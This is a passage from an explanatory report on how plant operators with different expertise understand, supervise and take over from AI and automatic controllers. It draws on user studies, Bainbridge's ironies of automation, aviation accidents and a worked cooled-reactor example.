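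The trainee's version is the longest, at 70 words. It explains each step from cause to effect and gives a value at which to call for help. It leaves out the probability of the start-up, because a trainee would have trouble deciding what to do with "80% likely". As a result, the trainee will assume the start-up is certain, and if the start-up doesn't happen, won't know why the feed has fallen.

The experienced operator's version is less than half as long and leaves out the physics. It keeps the cause of the feed cut, which experience with the reactor could not reveal. A valve that closes at a steady temperature often means that the reaction is weakening and unreacted material may be building up in the tank, so an operator who overlooked the slow fall in feed might stop the feed altogether. Stating the cause keeps the operator from mistaking the feed cut for a weakening reaction. The shorter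 version presents the uncertainty about the start-up as a phone call to make, so the operator doesn't have to interpret a percentage.

The third version is for the process engineer, who is not running the shift, so it contains no instructions. It lists what the engineer could change and what each change would be worth. It also gives the model's estimate of the cooler's condition, which the engineer can compare with the last inspection. An operator with little AI expertise could badly misread this version, for example by mistaking the estimate "heat transfer 80% of clean" for a measurement.

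### Feature importance in a copper mine and a pulp mill

The 14 operators who saw the forecasting model took part in EXPLAIN, a 2022–2025 research project on explainable AI for industry. Eight worked in copper flotation, which uses air bubbles to lift copper minerals out of a slurry of ground ore. The other six ran a digester, which cooks wood chips to remove lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres. Their target was the *kappa value*, a measure of the lignin left in the pulp. Adjustments to a digester take hours to have a visible effect, so a good forecast would be useful.

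The researchers put the forecast on a dashboard with a table of feature importance scores for the sensors. Most operators did not understand the table at first glance, but it helped them decide which sensors to look at first. Those with less knowledge of AI assumed that an important sensor was a cause of the predicted change. The digester operators were puzzled that kappa was an important input to the forecast of kappa. This looks like a mistake to operators, who think of the process as a chain of causes, but data scientists expect it because the present value of something that changes slowly is a good guide to its next value.

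The flotation model also used inputs that exist only inside the software, such as a coded day of the month. Operators couldn't see why these were included. Even after looking through a sensor's readings, they couldn't work out why it had received a particular score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people judge a situation by combinations of readings and the causes that connect them, which a list of separate scores can't show. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook based on the research, describes the same mismatch between importance scores, which often reflect correlations, and operators, who look for causes.

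In the cooled reactor, a model that forecasts overheating might give its highest score to the valve position, because overheating often follows when the valve is far open. Someone who read this as a cause would want to close the valve, which would make the reactor overheat sooner. A veteran would never do that, but would more likely find the explanation absurd and ignore a correct forecast.

Another part of the dashboard showed how often past forecasts had fallen within certain ranges. Some operators mistook these ranges for the limits that copper recovery or kappa should stay within. Even after the researchers corrected this mistake, the operators generally did not use the track record to judge the forecast. A track record may therefore help operators only if they are trained to use it or see it in a plainer form, such as a count of correct warnings.

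*Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a more demanding test with the same 14 people. A researcher covered the forecast with paper and asked the operator to predict it from the explanations, which somebody who understands why a model produces its forecasts should be able to do. Only four operators used the importance scores and similar information for their predictions, and all four had shown a better grasp of the explanations earlier in the session. The exact share is uncertain because the results cover 13 people, in groups that do not match the numbers at the two plants.

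The others checked their usual sensors and predicted what the process would do, rather than what the model would output. This is reasonable, and the two predictions often agree, but they differ when the model is wrong, which is when an operator's oversight is needed. All eight flotation operators also struggled to find what they wanted, because the dashboard lacked some of the sensors they normally rely on. An explanation restricted to a model's inputs will leave out anything else an experienced operator would check.

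The operators tried the dashboard on a separate computer outside the control room, because interfering with the running process would have been a safety risk. They were also seeing it for the first time, so practice might remove some of the misunderstandings, though probably not the objection that the scores don't correspond to causes.

### Searching the past for a match

The design of EXPLAIN's next prototype was based on what operators already do. For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues interviewed ten operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants, most of whom had no idea how AI models work. When kappa drifts, these operators plot the related variables on one chart and look back over up to 8 hours for anything unusual. If the cause is still unclear, they search weeks, months or a year back for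 a similar situation and see what helped then. This resembles the recognition that Klein described, except that the operators use the plant's records instead of their own memory.

The prototype did part of this search for them:

1. It displayed a forecast of kappa that had left the desired range, between 27 and 32 around an ideal of 30.
2. It searched the historical data for the five most similar situations in which kappa had stayed within that range.
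3. The operator picked one of them and compared its sensor readings with the present ones on a single chart.
4. A bar chart beside it compared the importance scores in the two situations.

The researchers call the five past situations counterfactuals, but acknowledge that this is not the usual sense of the word, because the software did not look for the smallest change that would have kept kappa in range. A past situation may differ from today's in many ways, and the operator still has to find the difference that matters.

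Five operators at one plant tried the prototype in February 2024. Four of them said that the past cases and the importance scores together helped them most to understand the forecast. For deciding what to adjust, three chose the past cases alone and one chose both. Nearly all used the comparison chart heavily, and some relied mainly on it. Several were dissatisfied when the past readings did not closely match the present ones. They also wanted to know the date, whether a value came from a sensor or the laboratory, and what else was happening in the plant at the time.

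The researchers discovered too late to fix it that some sensors in the prototype had the wrong names, so they told the participants to treat it as a mock-up. The operators' stated preferences may still be valid, but the test can't show that anyone made better decisions. Its most useful result is the operators' requests for context, because two situations can produce the same sensor readings and still differ in something that no sensor measures, such as the wood. A veteran would ask about that difference, while a trainee might copy the adjustment from the earlier situation.

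Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025), in *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, interviewed five paper mill operators about how they would like to communicate with an AI system. The least experienced had between one and three years of experience, and the most experienced had more than 11. The researchers report that the operators wanted brief, direct exchanges, and describe no difference between newer and more experienced operators. One operator thought the system should respond to a disagreement with a question or another suggestion, as a colleague would. Five interviews are too few to rule out a difference, but they give no reason to assume that less experienced operators want longer texts.

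### Experts and students in air traffic control

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) directly compared 11 experts with 10 students close to the end of their training. The experts had an average of 15 years' experience, and most were now instructors. In a simulator, software looked for ways to keep aircraft apart by generating many possible sets of routes, keeping mostly the best ones, and combining and altering them to produce better ones.

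One display showed only the chosen solution, with the new route and the instructions to give. The other added a heat map of the routes the software had explored, with safe areas in green and unsafe ones in red. The map showed, for example, whether an aircraft could also turn left and how long that would remain safe.

The researchers estimated mental workload from brain activity, with electrodes on the scalp:

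W = θ(front) / α(back)

Here θ and α are the strengths of two brain rhythms. With greater mental effort, θ tends to rise at the front of the head and α to fall towards the back, so W goes up. Workload was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), and the reduction was similar for experts and students (p = 0.94 for a difference between the groups). In questionnaires, participants were also more willing to use the tool with the heat map, and this effect did not differ significantly between the groups either.

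In the interviews, students generally liked the heat map, while experts preferred the plain solution and worried that the map would clutter the screen and hide something critical. Cartocci and colleagues conclude that developers should tailor explanations to expertise, but the case for this rests on what experts said they preferred. The workload measurements don't support it, since one display reduced workload in both groups.

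With groups of 11 and 10 people, the experiment could easily miss a real difference, because the heat map's effect would have to differ between the groups by about 1.2 standard deviations to be detected reliably. The students were also far from novices at the job, since they had almost finished their training, and the software's way of searching for routes was probably as new to the experts as to them. If the heat map mainly made up for a lack of knowledge about the AI, there is no reason to expect 15 years of controlling aircraft to make it redundant.

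Lower workload doesn't show that the controllers checked the solutions better. They may have understood the solutions with less effort, or accepted them more readily. Researchers should therefore test the experts' concern about clutter with some bad solutions included. Participants saw a use for the heat map in training and planning, where there is less time pressure.

### When novices and experts step in

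Expertise can also change how an operator responds when a controller seems to be in trouble. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. They could help it once in each tunnel by marking a point for it to drive to. At some stage the robot got stuck or made a poor choice, and everyone saw the same recording until they intervened.

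The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants. The novices reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped near a wall. Experienced participants gave the robot time to free itself because they knew it sometimes could. The robot explored more of the tunnels with their help than with the novices' help, and it did no better with the novices' help than with none. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did best without any help.

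Expertise here meant familiarity with robots, AI and this simulator, so the experiment concerns control and AI expertise and included no equivalent of a process veteran. Its statistics are also too optimistic because they treat the 108 interventions as if 108 different people had made them, when each person made four. No participant received an explanation. The finding still suggests that an explanation for a novice should include whether the system is still coping and at what point it no longer is. The trainee's text for the cooling valve uses the 75% figure to do this.

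In a plant, intervening too early can do less harm than intervening too late. People who helped the robot too early left some of the tunnel unexplored, whereas an operator who cuts the reactor's feed too late can lose ten times as much production as one who cuts it unnecessarily. Designers who want trainees to be more patient with a controller should first work out how much could be lost by waiting when the controller is failing.

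### Who sets the level of detail

Under objective EXP-13 of EASA's concept paper, the developer should define an explanation's level of detail according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general trust in the system. EASA expects a novice to need more detail than an experienced user to follow a proposal. It also warns that a detailed explanation takes effort to process, while a very short one can leave the user without enough understanding.

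Adjusting detail to how much operators trust a system can reduce safety. EASA reasons that users who trust a system may accept less detail, and that those with little trust may ask for more. A display built on this principle would give the least detail to the people most likely to accept a bad recommendation. EASA also told aviation authorities in September 2026 that operators may trust a system too much. It would be safer to show every operator the evidence that could reveal an error, and to adjust only the background material to their trust.

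Under Objective EXP-14, users should be able to change the level of detail where the system allows customisation. The accompanying guidance gives three ways to set the level: the designer chooses a default, the user selects a level beforehand, or the system adapts to the context within bounds the designer has fixed.

| Who sets it | What speaks for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | Everyone sees the same display, and the plant can test it in advance | The display suits nobody exactly |
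| The user | Operators can skip what they know | They may not know what they are missing |
| An adaptive system | It takes none of the operator's time | It can misjudge the person or the moment |

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), letting participants choose their level of transparency did not improve how accurately they used advice, compared with a fixed display. The two studies used the same kind of vehicle-choice task as Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, with advice that was sometimes wrong. Participants worked with low transparency, high transparency, or whichever of the two they selected. When given the choice, they selected high transparency on 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult to them. Their selections did not depend on whether the decision was risky.

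The experiment was a fairly weak test of choice, because the high level made decisions faster but did not improve accuracy either, so operators had little accuracy to gain by switching between displays. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled all their experiments with this task, high transparency improved accuracy, shortened decisions and reduced perceived workload. For this task at least, a fixed and fairly detailed display looks like the best choice. The finding on risk might worry a plant most, since it would want operators to ask for more evidence when a mistake would be expensive.

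A further problem with letting novices choose the level of detail is that they could well select the shortest explanations if they go by their confidence. In the robot experiment, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as experienced participants (6.8) and well above intermediate participants (4.2). These averages are rough because eight of the 27 participants did not give usable answers.

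### Misjudged expertise, changing displays and shared screens

Jiang and colleagues suggest that robots could estimate a person's expertise from their behaviour and adapt to it. A control system could do the same, for example by measuring how quickly an operator opens the right trend. Suppose that the software classifies 90% of trainees and 90% of experienced operators correctly, and that trainees make up 10% of the people at the screen. In 100 shifts, it will correctly identify 9 trainees and mistake 9 experienced operators for trainees, so half of the people who receive the longer trainee version will be experienced operators. It will also give one trainee the short version. That may be the more dangerous error, because experienced operators can skip the extra detail, while the trainee won't see what the short version omits.

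A personal profile could work better than guessing expertise from behaviour if it recorded process, control and AI expertise separately. The plant could fill it in from simulator sessions, using questions like those in the first table. The profile would need updating when an operator moves from the reactor to a distillation column, which makes them partly a beginner again, and when engineers retrain the AI controller, which does the same to every operator.

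Displays that adapt also become harder to read at a glance. Operators learn where each item belongs and notice when it looks different. If the line about the second thermometer appears on Monday and not on Tuesday, an operator can't tell whether the thermometers now agree or the software has hidden the line as no longer necessary for that operator. Such changes are safest at the start of a shift, with the operator's knowledge. During an upset, the display could add detail in a reserved space, but it should never remove anything the operator relies on.

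Perhaps the best argument for keeping versions similar is that operators rarely work entirely alone. Zhang and colleagues' study of copper and pulp operators points out that a single crew can contain a wide range of strategies and experience. EASA considers it fundamental that two pilots base their view of the weather on the same data source, because sources can differ in values and reliability. A trainee and a senior operator discussing a valve also need that common ground.

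The three explanations of the valve move fail this test. The trainee's version gives the expected position at 11:00 as 69%, while the experienced operator's gives only the positions before and after noon. If the trainee calls at 11:05 to report that the valve is still at 76%, the experienced operator has no figure to compare it with. A better design would start all three versions with the same lines: "Feed down to 95% by noon, because the cooling water will be warmer. Valve 69% at 11:00, 61% just before noon, 90% after." These 23 words take about 12 seconds to read at 120 words a minute. The physics for the trainee, the phone call for the experienced operator and the limits for the engineer could follow underneath, where anyone in the crew can open them.

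## What goes wrong when the control system acts by itself

When an AI controller works well, its operators may have little to do for weeks. They can then be badly prepared when it fails, even if they share a clear display. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, long before plants used learned controllers, and researchers still disagree about how far her argument holds.

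### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considers plants where a computer handles normal operation and a person has to take over in abnormal conditions. The argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify. The operator keeps the rest, including rare conditions that nobody knew how to program.
2. Controlling a process by hand is a skill, and it deteriorates when people don't use it.
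3. Diagnosing an unusual fault requires knowledge of the process. People build this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily when they seldom use it.
4. A quick decision also depends on knowing what the process is doing at that moment. This takes time to build up, and someone who isn't controlling the process doesn't have it.
5. People can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Their attention slips after about half an hour, however motivated they are.
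6. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and less other work.

Automation therefore leaves the operator with the hardest cases and takes away the practice and current knowledge that those cases demand.

Operators who lose manual skill mostly misjudge the timing and size of each move. Suppose the cooled reactor is at 82 °C, and opening the cooling valve by 10 percentage points will bring it back to 80 °C after 3 minutes. A practised operator makes that one move and waits. An operator out of practice sees no change after a minute and opens the valve by another 10 points, then does so again a minute later. By the time the first move takes effect, the reactor is on its way to 76 °C. The operator now has to reverse the extra moves, and can't easily tell whether the swing comes from the original fault or from their own actions.

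Knowing the current state of the process is a less obvious need but just as important. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who comes to the screen in response to an alarm has not had that time.

Alarms can do the watching that people can't, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge adds that a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, and then asks a person to check its decisions, which she calls an impossible task.

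That last point is too strong for many plants. The reactor's operator can see that two thermometers disagree without repeating the controller's calculation. Bainbridge allows for this kind of check, in which the operator judges only whether a decision is acceptable. But that judgment takes knowledge of the process, so the check gets weaker as the knowledge fades.

In 1983, Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. Lack of practice has become a more pressing problem since then. At Yokkaichi, an AI controller has run the distillation column for more than four years, so an operator who joined the control room last year may never have run it by hand for a full shift.

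She also expected operators who deal with frequent alarms to stay in practice. Removing unnecessary alarms, or buying a controller that prevents them, takes away some of that practice. The most successful automatic systems may therefore need the most spending on training, even when a company automated to save money.

### Five problems that look alike

Accident reports and research papers often run several problems together. They are worth separating because they call for different remedies.

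| Problem | What it would look like at the reactor |
|---|---|
| Loss of situation awareness | The operator doesn't know that the valve has reached 80% |
| Over-reliance | The operator sees the 80% but accepts the system's wrong message that the cooler is clean |
| Mode confusion | The operator thinks the controller is holding the temperature, but it is in a test mode that keeps the valve still |
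| Automation surprise | The controller starts to lower the feed, and the operator has no idea why |
| Loss of skill | The operator knows that the valve must open further, but moves it too far |

**Loss of situation awareness** means the operator no longer has an accurate picture of the process. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) discusses aviation cases in which the cockpit did not show crews what the automation was doing. In a well-known example from 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was busy with a faulty landing-gear light. Nobody was watching the altitude, so the crew did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding it, and the aircraft descended slowly into the Florida Everglades.

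**Over-reliance** can occur even when the operator is looking at the right display. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes an experiment with simulated air traffic control in which people had a simple aid alongside a more highly automated one. When the more automated aid failed, the simple one could help people, but it could make things worse if it failed too. People may have taken the simple aid's output as a second opinion. At the reactor, two displays that draw on the same broken thermometer could mislead an operator in this way.

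**Mode confusion** is a wrong belief about which mode an automatic system is in. In 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 expected the automatic throttle to maintain their speed as they approached San Francisco. It was in a mode that did not do so, and the aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway. A plant operator can make the same mistake after maintenance, when some control loops are back in automatic and others are still in manual.

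**Automation surprise** happens when the system does something, right or wrong, that the operator did not expect and can't explain. At Yokkaichi, the AI's valve moves made operators nervous enough to ask about stopping it, though the moves were part of a successful trial. An operator who can't tell an unusual good move from a bad one will either stop the controller too often or learn to ignore their unease.

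**Loss of skill** becomes visible only after the operator takes over. *Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes a six-hour accident at a plant in Nanjing that separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon for a steelworks. A model predictive control algorithm was changing the plant's output when a reading of argon content was about 2.6% too low. The algorithm acted on the false reading and caused a nitrogen blockage, which spoils the products and can shut the plant down. The operators did not understand the algorithm's abnormal moves and left it on until an indicator fell to its alarm limit of 97%. They then took over, but their manual control was slow and inefficient, and the indicator dropped below 92%, the point at which production has to stop.

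The accident also involved poor situation awareness and probably over-reliance. It is stronger evidence that the operators lacked skill than that they had lost it, because nobody had measured how well they handled such a situation before the algorithm was introduced. With a better display, they might have switched off the algorithm sooner, but their valve moves would not have improved.

### How a good controller hides a fault

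Bainbridge warns that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until correction is no longer possible. As the fouling cooler loses one percentage point of heat transfer every three days, the controller compensates by opening the valve, which goes from 40% open on day 0 to fully open on day 69.

The temperature stays at 80 °C throughout, and even an operator who watches the valve can badly overestimate how much time is left. The last two columns compare an estimate based on the valve's movement over the previous 15 days with the actual time left.

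| Day | Heat transfer lost | Reactor | Valve | Days left, judging by the valve | Days actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 80 °C | 51% | 108 | 39 |
| 45 | 15% | 80 °C | 62% | 55 | 24 |
| 60 | 20% | 80 °C | 80% | 17 | 9 |

The valve misleads because it opens faster and faster as the cooler gets dirtier, although the fouling itself is steady. The display that would have revealed the shrinking margin is a trend of the heat transfer, with a line marking the 23% loss at which the valve can open no further. The plant can calculate it from measurements it may already have:

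U = Q / (A·ΔT)

Here Q, the heat removed, is calculated from the cooling water's flow and temperature rise. Fouling appears as a straight line on this display, so on day 45 an operator could extend the line with a ruler and read off 24 days.

The heat transfer trend has another advantage when the controller also sets the feed. On the morning the controller lowered the feed ahead of another unit's start-up, the valve closed from 80% to 61% while the cooler stayed just as dirty. The valve position made it look as if the margin was growing, whereas a trend of U would have stayed at 80% of its clean value.

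Hidden fouling also makes the eventual failure more abrupt. If the cooling water warms from 20 °C to 24 °C when the cooler is clean, the valve opens from 40% to 50% and nothing else happens. On day 60, the same warming would require the valve to be 133% open, which is more than fully open. An operator who has often seen the plant cope with warm water has no reason to expect trouble, and may blame the water rather than two months of deposits.

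Something similar happened on Air Transat Flight 236 in 2001, when fuel leaked on the right side of the aircraft. An automatic system, working as its designers intended, pumped fuel forward from the tail, which made up for part of the loss and delayed the warning that the tanks were out of balance. Both engines ran out of fuel over the Atlantic, and the pilots glided to a landing in the Azores.

Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor their own outputs for unusual movements and fail obviously. For the reactor, this would mean an alert when heat transfer is two weeks from becoming inadequate, or when the valve is much further open than a clean cooler would require. Neither alert would help if the outlet water sensor drifted, because U is calculated from its readings. Plant staff would have to check the calculated U against an inspection from time to time.

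### The Boeing 737 MAX

When a controller masks a fouling cooler, the operator at least knows that the controller exists. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the automatic function itself was hidden. This function, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down. The crashes of a Lion Air aircraft in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft in March 2019 killed 346 people.

In each accident MCAS relied on a single sensor that was giving a false reading. The pilots could counter its push with a switch on the control column, but a few seconds later it would push again. To a crew that did not know of MCAS, this looked like a series of separate problems, with warnings about speed and altitude arriving at the same time. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the electric motor that moves the tail surface, flew on by hand and landed safely.

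A crew could stop MCAS without knowing what it was, but whether they would do so in time depended too much on luck. Of the five problems, surprise fits this case best. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first crash, so they were not relying on it too much, and they could not have noticed it by paying closer attention because it had no display.

After the accidents, Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how often and how far it could act. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design as layers of separate rules and the new version as adding further conditions to them. The changes make a repeat of the same failure much less likely, but they also give pilots more rules to understand.

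A process plant could acquire a function like this through a software update. Suppose a routine protects the reactor from overcooling by closing the valve 10 points whenever the outlet water sensor reads below 25 °C, and checks again every 5 minutes. If the sensor fails and reads low, the operator will open the valve and then find it closing again. An operator who doesn't know about the routine will probably suspect a sticking valve and send a technician to the wrong place. A line on the valve's display, such as "closed by overcooling protection", would explain the movement and take almost no effort to add.

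### Taking over

A *takeover* is the passing of control from the automatic system to the operator. It involves more than pressing a button, because the operator has to know several things at the moment of pressing it:

- where the process is and how fast it is moving;
- what the controller was trying to do, and what it had planned next;
- which automatic functions will stay on, since a controller that still sets the feed may react to every move of the valve;
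- whether a false measurement caused the trouble, because the same measurement will mislead the operator too.

This is a lot to learn in an emergency, so operators have to learn much of it in training. Casner and Hutchins (2019) recall in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* that working with automation in aviation required more knowledge of how it works than people had expected.

#### Passing control without a jump

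The valve should not jump when control switches between automatic and manual. Engineers call a switch without a jump *bumpless transfer*. This is simple when switching from automatic to manual, because the manual setting starts at the controller's last output. A valve at 80% stays at 80% until the operator moves it.

The way back is harder, because the integral term I of a PID controller may be out of date. Suppose that the operator has opened the valve to 70% by hand and the reactor is at 81 °C. With Kp at 5% per degree, the proportional term is 5 points. If I still has its old value of 46, the controller will ask for 51%, and the valve will drop by 19 points at once. To prevent this, the software resets the integral term just before the switch:

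I = u_manual − Kp·e = 70 − 5 = 65

The controller then starts at exactly 70% and moves away from it gradually.

A learned controller that turns measurements directly into a valve position has no integral term to reset. Its developers can have it put out changes instead of positions, in which case there is no jump. Or they can blend the two outputs:

u = (1 − w)·u_operator + w·u_AI

where w rises from 0 to 1 over, say, 10 minutes. If the operator has the valve at 70% and the controller wants 51%, the valve closes by 1.9 points a minute, and the operator has time to object.

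A smooth transfer from automatic to manual control can still be dangerous, because the controller may have been making small corrections that the operator must now make. Before Aeroflot-Nord Flight 821 crashed in 2008, the autopilot had been compensating for unequal engine thrust. When it disengaged, the pilots had to deal with an imbalance they had not felt building up. At the moment of takeover, a plant display should therefore show the controller's moves over the last half hour as well as the final valve position.

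Taking over only part of the process is no easier. Yang and colleagues had a novice control one of ten settings in an air separation simulator while the algorithm ran the other nine. The novice changed the oxygen flow without coordinating it with the other flows, and the process began to fluctuate.

#### How long it takes

The same researchers measured how quickly operators take back control from an algorithm that has gone wrong. A 5% change in an air separation plant's output must be completed within 20 minutes, and an operator working by hand typically makes 80 to 100 moves, or one every 12 to 15 seconds. For three such tasks on a training simulator, the researchers programmed the algorithm to make wrong decisions at set times. Two novice operators had to notice the errors, take control and finish the job by hand.

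The fastest of only six takeovers came 114 seconds after the algorithm's error. Yang and colleagues attribute the delay to the process, where a wrong decision takes a while to have visible effects, so the figure is a poor estimate for other plants. The people who took over had also been given the task of catching the algorithm's errors. A crew that has seen a controller work well for months would probably be slower.

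Even so, the figure shows how little time a fast fault leaves. Suppose the reactor's controller wrongly closes the cooling valve and the temperature starts to rise from 80 °C.

| Rate of heating | Last moment to act, counted from the error | Time left after 114 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C a minute | 17 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| 5 °C a minute | 3 minutes | 66 seconds |

Cutting the feed takes the operator 1.5 minutes, so if the temperature rises 5 °C a minute, even the study's fastest takeover would be too late. At 1.5 °C a minute, an operator who waits for the 95 °C alarm has 7 minutes, and one who notices the error early has more than twice as long. Recognising a controller's errors before any alarm therefore helps a lot, but only when the fault develops slowly.

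### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge's argument suggests that the more a system does by itself, the better the results in normal operation and the worse the results when it fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They disagree about whether it holds for expert operators.

A higher degree of automation tends to improve routine performance but worsen performance after the automation fails. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, who pooled 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it takes over more of a task, or later parts of it, such as choosing an action rather than only analysing the situation. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if every step up in automation improved performance and −1 if every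 step worsened it. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed, which nine of the experiments measured.

The effect looked much stronger where the more automated version chose actions for people, with an average of −0.90 for performance after a failure. An AI controller always chooses actions, so this result would matter greatly for process plants. But only two of the six experiments in that comparison measured performance after a failure, and both came from the same research group. One was reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

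Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that most of the 18 experiments used students and simple laboratory tasks. They tabulate 15 correlations from the four experiments that did not use students and one of their own, and 12 of these are zero. This is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it looks, because a zero means only that no difference was statistically significant, and one of the experiments had just six participants.

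*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) describes an experiment in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Eight licensed crews carried out procedures on a computer, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. In each run a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to deal with it. The paper reports that more automation did not worsen performance after the failure, and that situation awareness improved with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

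Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that this experiment tested a valve failure rather than an automation failure. A system that helps people carry out procedures might well help them with a stuck valve. They also object that the test of situation awareness had crews identify which measurements were important rather than report their values. Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference. The crews reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased.

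Jamieson and Skraaning have answered part of this by adding data from two more scenarios, after which the effect on performance was still far from significant. The objection about the valve is harder to settle because the two sides are talking about different events. In the nuclear experiment the plant broke and the software could not carry on, whereas in Nanjing a false reading led the software to do the wrong thing. An operator of an AI controller has to be ready for both, but the experiment with licensed crews provides little evidence about the second.

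It is not known whether more automation makes expert operators worse at handling failures, and the nuclear result does not justify automating further. We still lack an experiment in which experienced crews work for a long time with a controller that is nearly always right and then makes one serious mistake. In the nuclear experiment, each crew met a stuck valve in all four runs, so only the first can have been a real surprise.

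### Remedies for passive supervision

Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. This maintains their manual skill and reminds them how the process responds. If a controller uses 40% less steam than manual control, as ENEOS reports for Yokkaichi, half an hour of manual control in each eight-hour shift would only reduce the saving from 40% to 37.5%.

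Running the plant by hand does little to prepare operators for faults, because they can do it only when conditions are calm. On day 60 of the fouling, it might not be safe. Operators should practise handling faults in a simulator, but instructors can include only the faults they have thought of. For faults they haven't foreseen, Bainbridge recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

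She also advises against adding artificial computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the errors in a simulator. In one of their training modes, the algorithm picks at random from nine faulty ways of working and one correct one, and the trainee decides whether to take control. Their experiment didn't test this mode separately. It compared a novice trained by the algorithm with one trained by an expert colleague. The novice trained by the algorithm scored higher in manual operation (91.7 against 85.3 out of 100) and took over sooner when the algorithm erred. With only one person in each group, the difference may not be due to the training.

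Displays of the remaining margin, such as the trend of heat transfer, help an operator who has the skill to act but no sign that action is needed. But Bainbridge expects people to stop watching a display if failures are very rare, so a margin display should come with an alert. The margin will also be wrong if the measurements behind it are wrong, as would have happened in Nanjing with a margin that depended on the false argon reading.

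The most ambitious proposal is to change the operator's job. Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* that explanations alone aren't enough when the operator only supervises passively. They would replace one large AI system with many small ones, called primitives, each doing a job that people can easily understand. The operator would set the strategy and priorities and decide which primitives to use.

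Finding suitable primitives starts with breaking a job down into goals, tasks and subtasks. Each one is rated, starting from the smallest, as low, medium or high on three criteria: whether its purpose is clear, whether people can follow how it reaches its result, and whether it is a manageable size. If a subtask falls short, the next level up is considered. In railway control, "select the best rerouting strategy" fails because it combines several decisions. "Identify the trains that a blocked section will affect in a given period" is a much better candidate.

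For the reactor, one primitive could hold the temperature with the valve, another could change the feed at a set rate, and a third could estimate when the cooler will need cleaning. The operator would choose the feed target and the cleaning date. To plan the cleaning, the operator has to follow the state of the cooler, and so would know about the shrinking margin without an explanation.

Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested such a system, and the idea faces two difficulties in a process plant. Simple parts can interact in complicated ways. If the valve reaches its limit while the feed primitive is still raising the feed, the reactor overheats even though both are working as designed. The operator would have to foresee this, or the designers would have to add a rule that links the two, and with enough such rules the system becomes hard to understand again. A plant may also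 lose some of the benefit of AI control, which can come from moving several valves together in ways that no operator would have chosen.

The active role fits decisions that take hours or days, such as when to clean the cooler or how much to produce overnight, but an operator can't direct the primitives during a fault that heats the reactor by 5 °C a minute. An operator who had made the slower decisions that morning would at least know, when the emergency began, how dirty the cooler was and how much further the valve could open.

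## When an operator's oversight can be counted as a safeguard

An operator who has followed the state of the cooler is better prepared for an emergency. A plant that relies on this operator for safety also needs an estimate of how often the operator will take the right action in time. Process safety engineers already have a method for making this estimate, and it credits the operator with much less than the phrase "a human is supervising" suggests.

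### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They call a person's oversight effective if and only if the person has:

- **causal power**, meaning that some available action would really change the outcome;
- **epistemic access**, meaning enough knowledge to see the risk and pick that action;
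- **self-control**, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a very dull job can take away;
- **fitting intentions**, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk and gives other interests their proper weight.

The table applies these conditions to the operator of the cooled reactor after the 95 °C alarm.

| Condition | Heating at 1.5 °C a minute | Heating at 5 °C a minute |
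|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Yes, if the operator cuts the feed within 7 minutes | No, because a feed cut takes 3 minutes to work and the shutdown comes in 3 |
| Epistemic access | Probably, since checking and acting take about 5 minutes | Too late to be of use |
| Self-control | Yes, unless the operator is worn out or overloaded | The same, but it can't change the outcome |
| Fitting intentions | Depends on how the plant treats a needless feed cut | The same, but it can't change the outcome |

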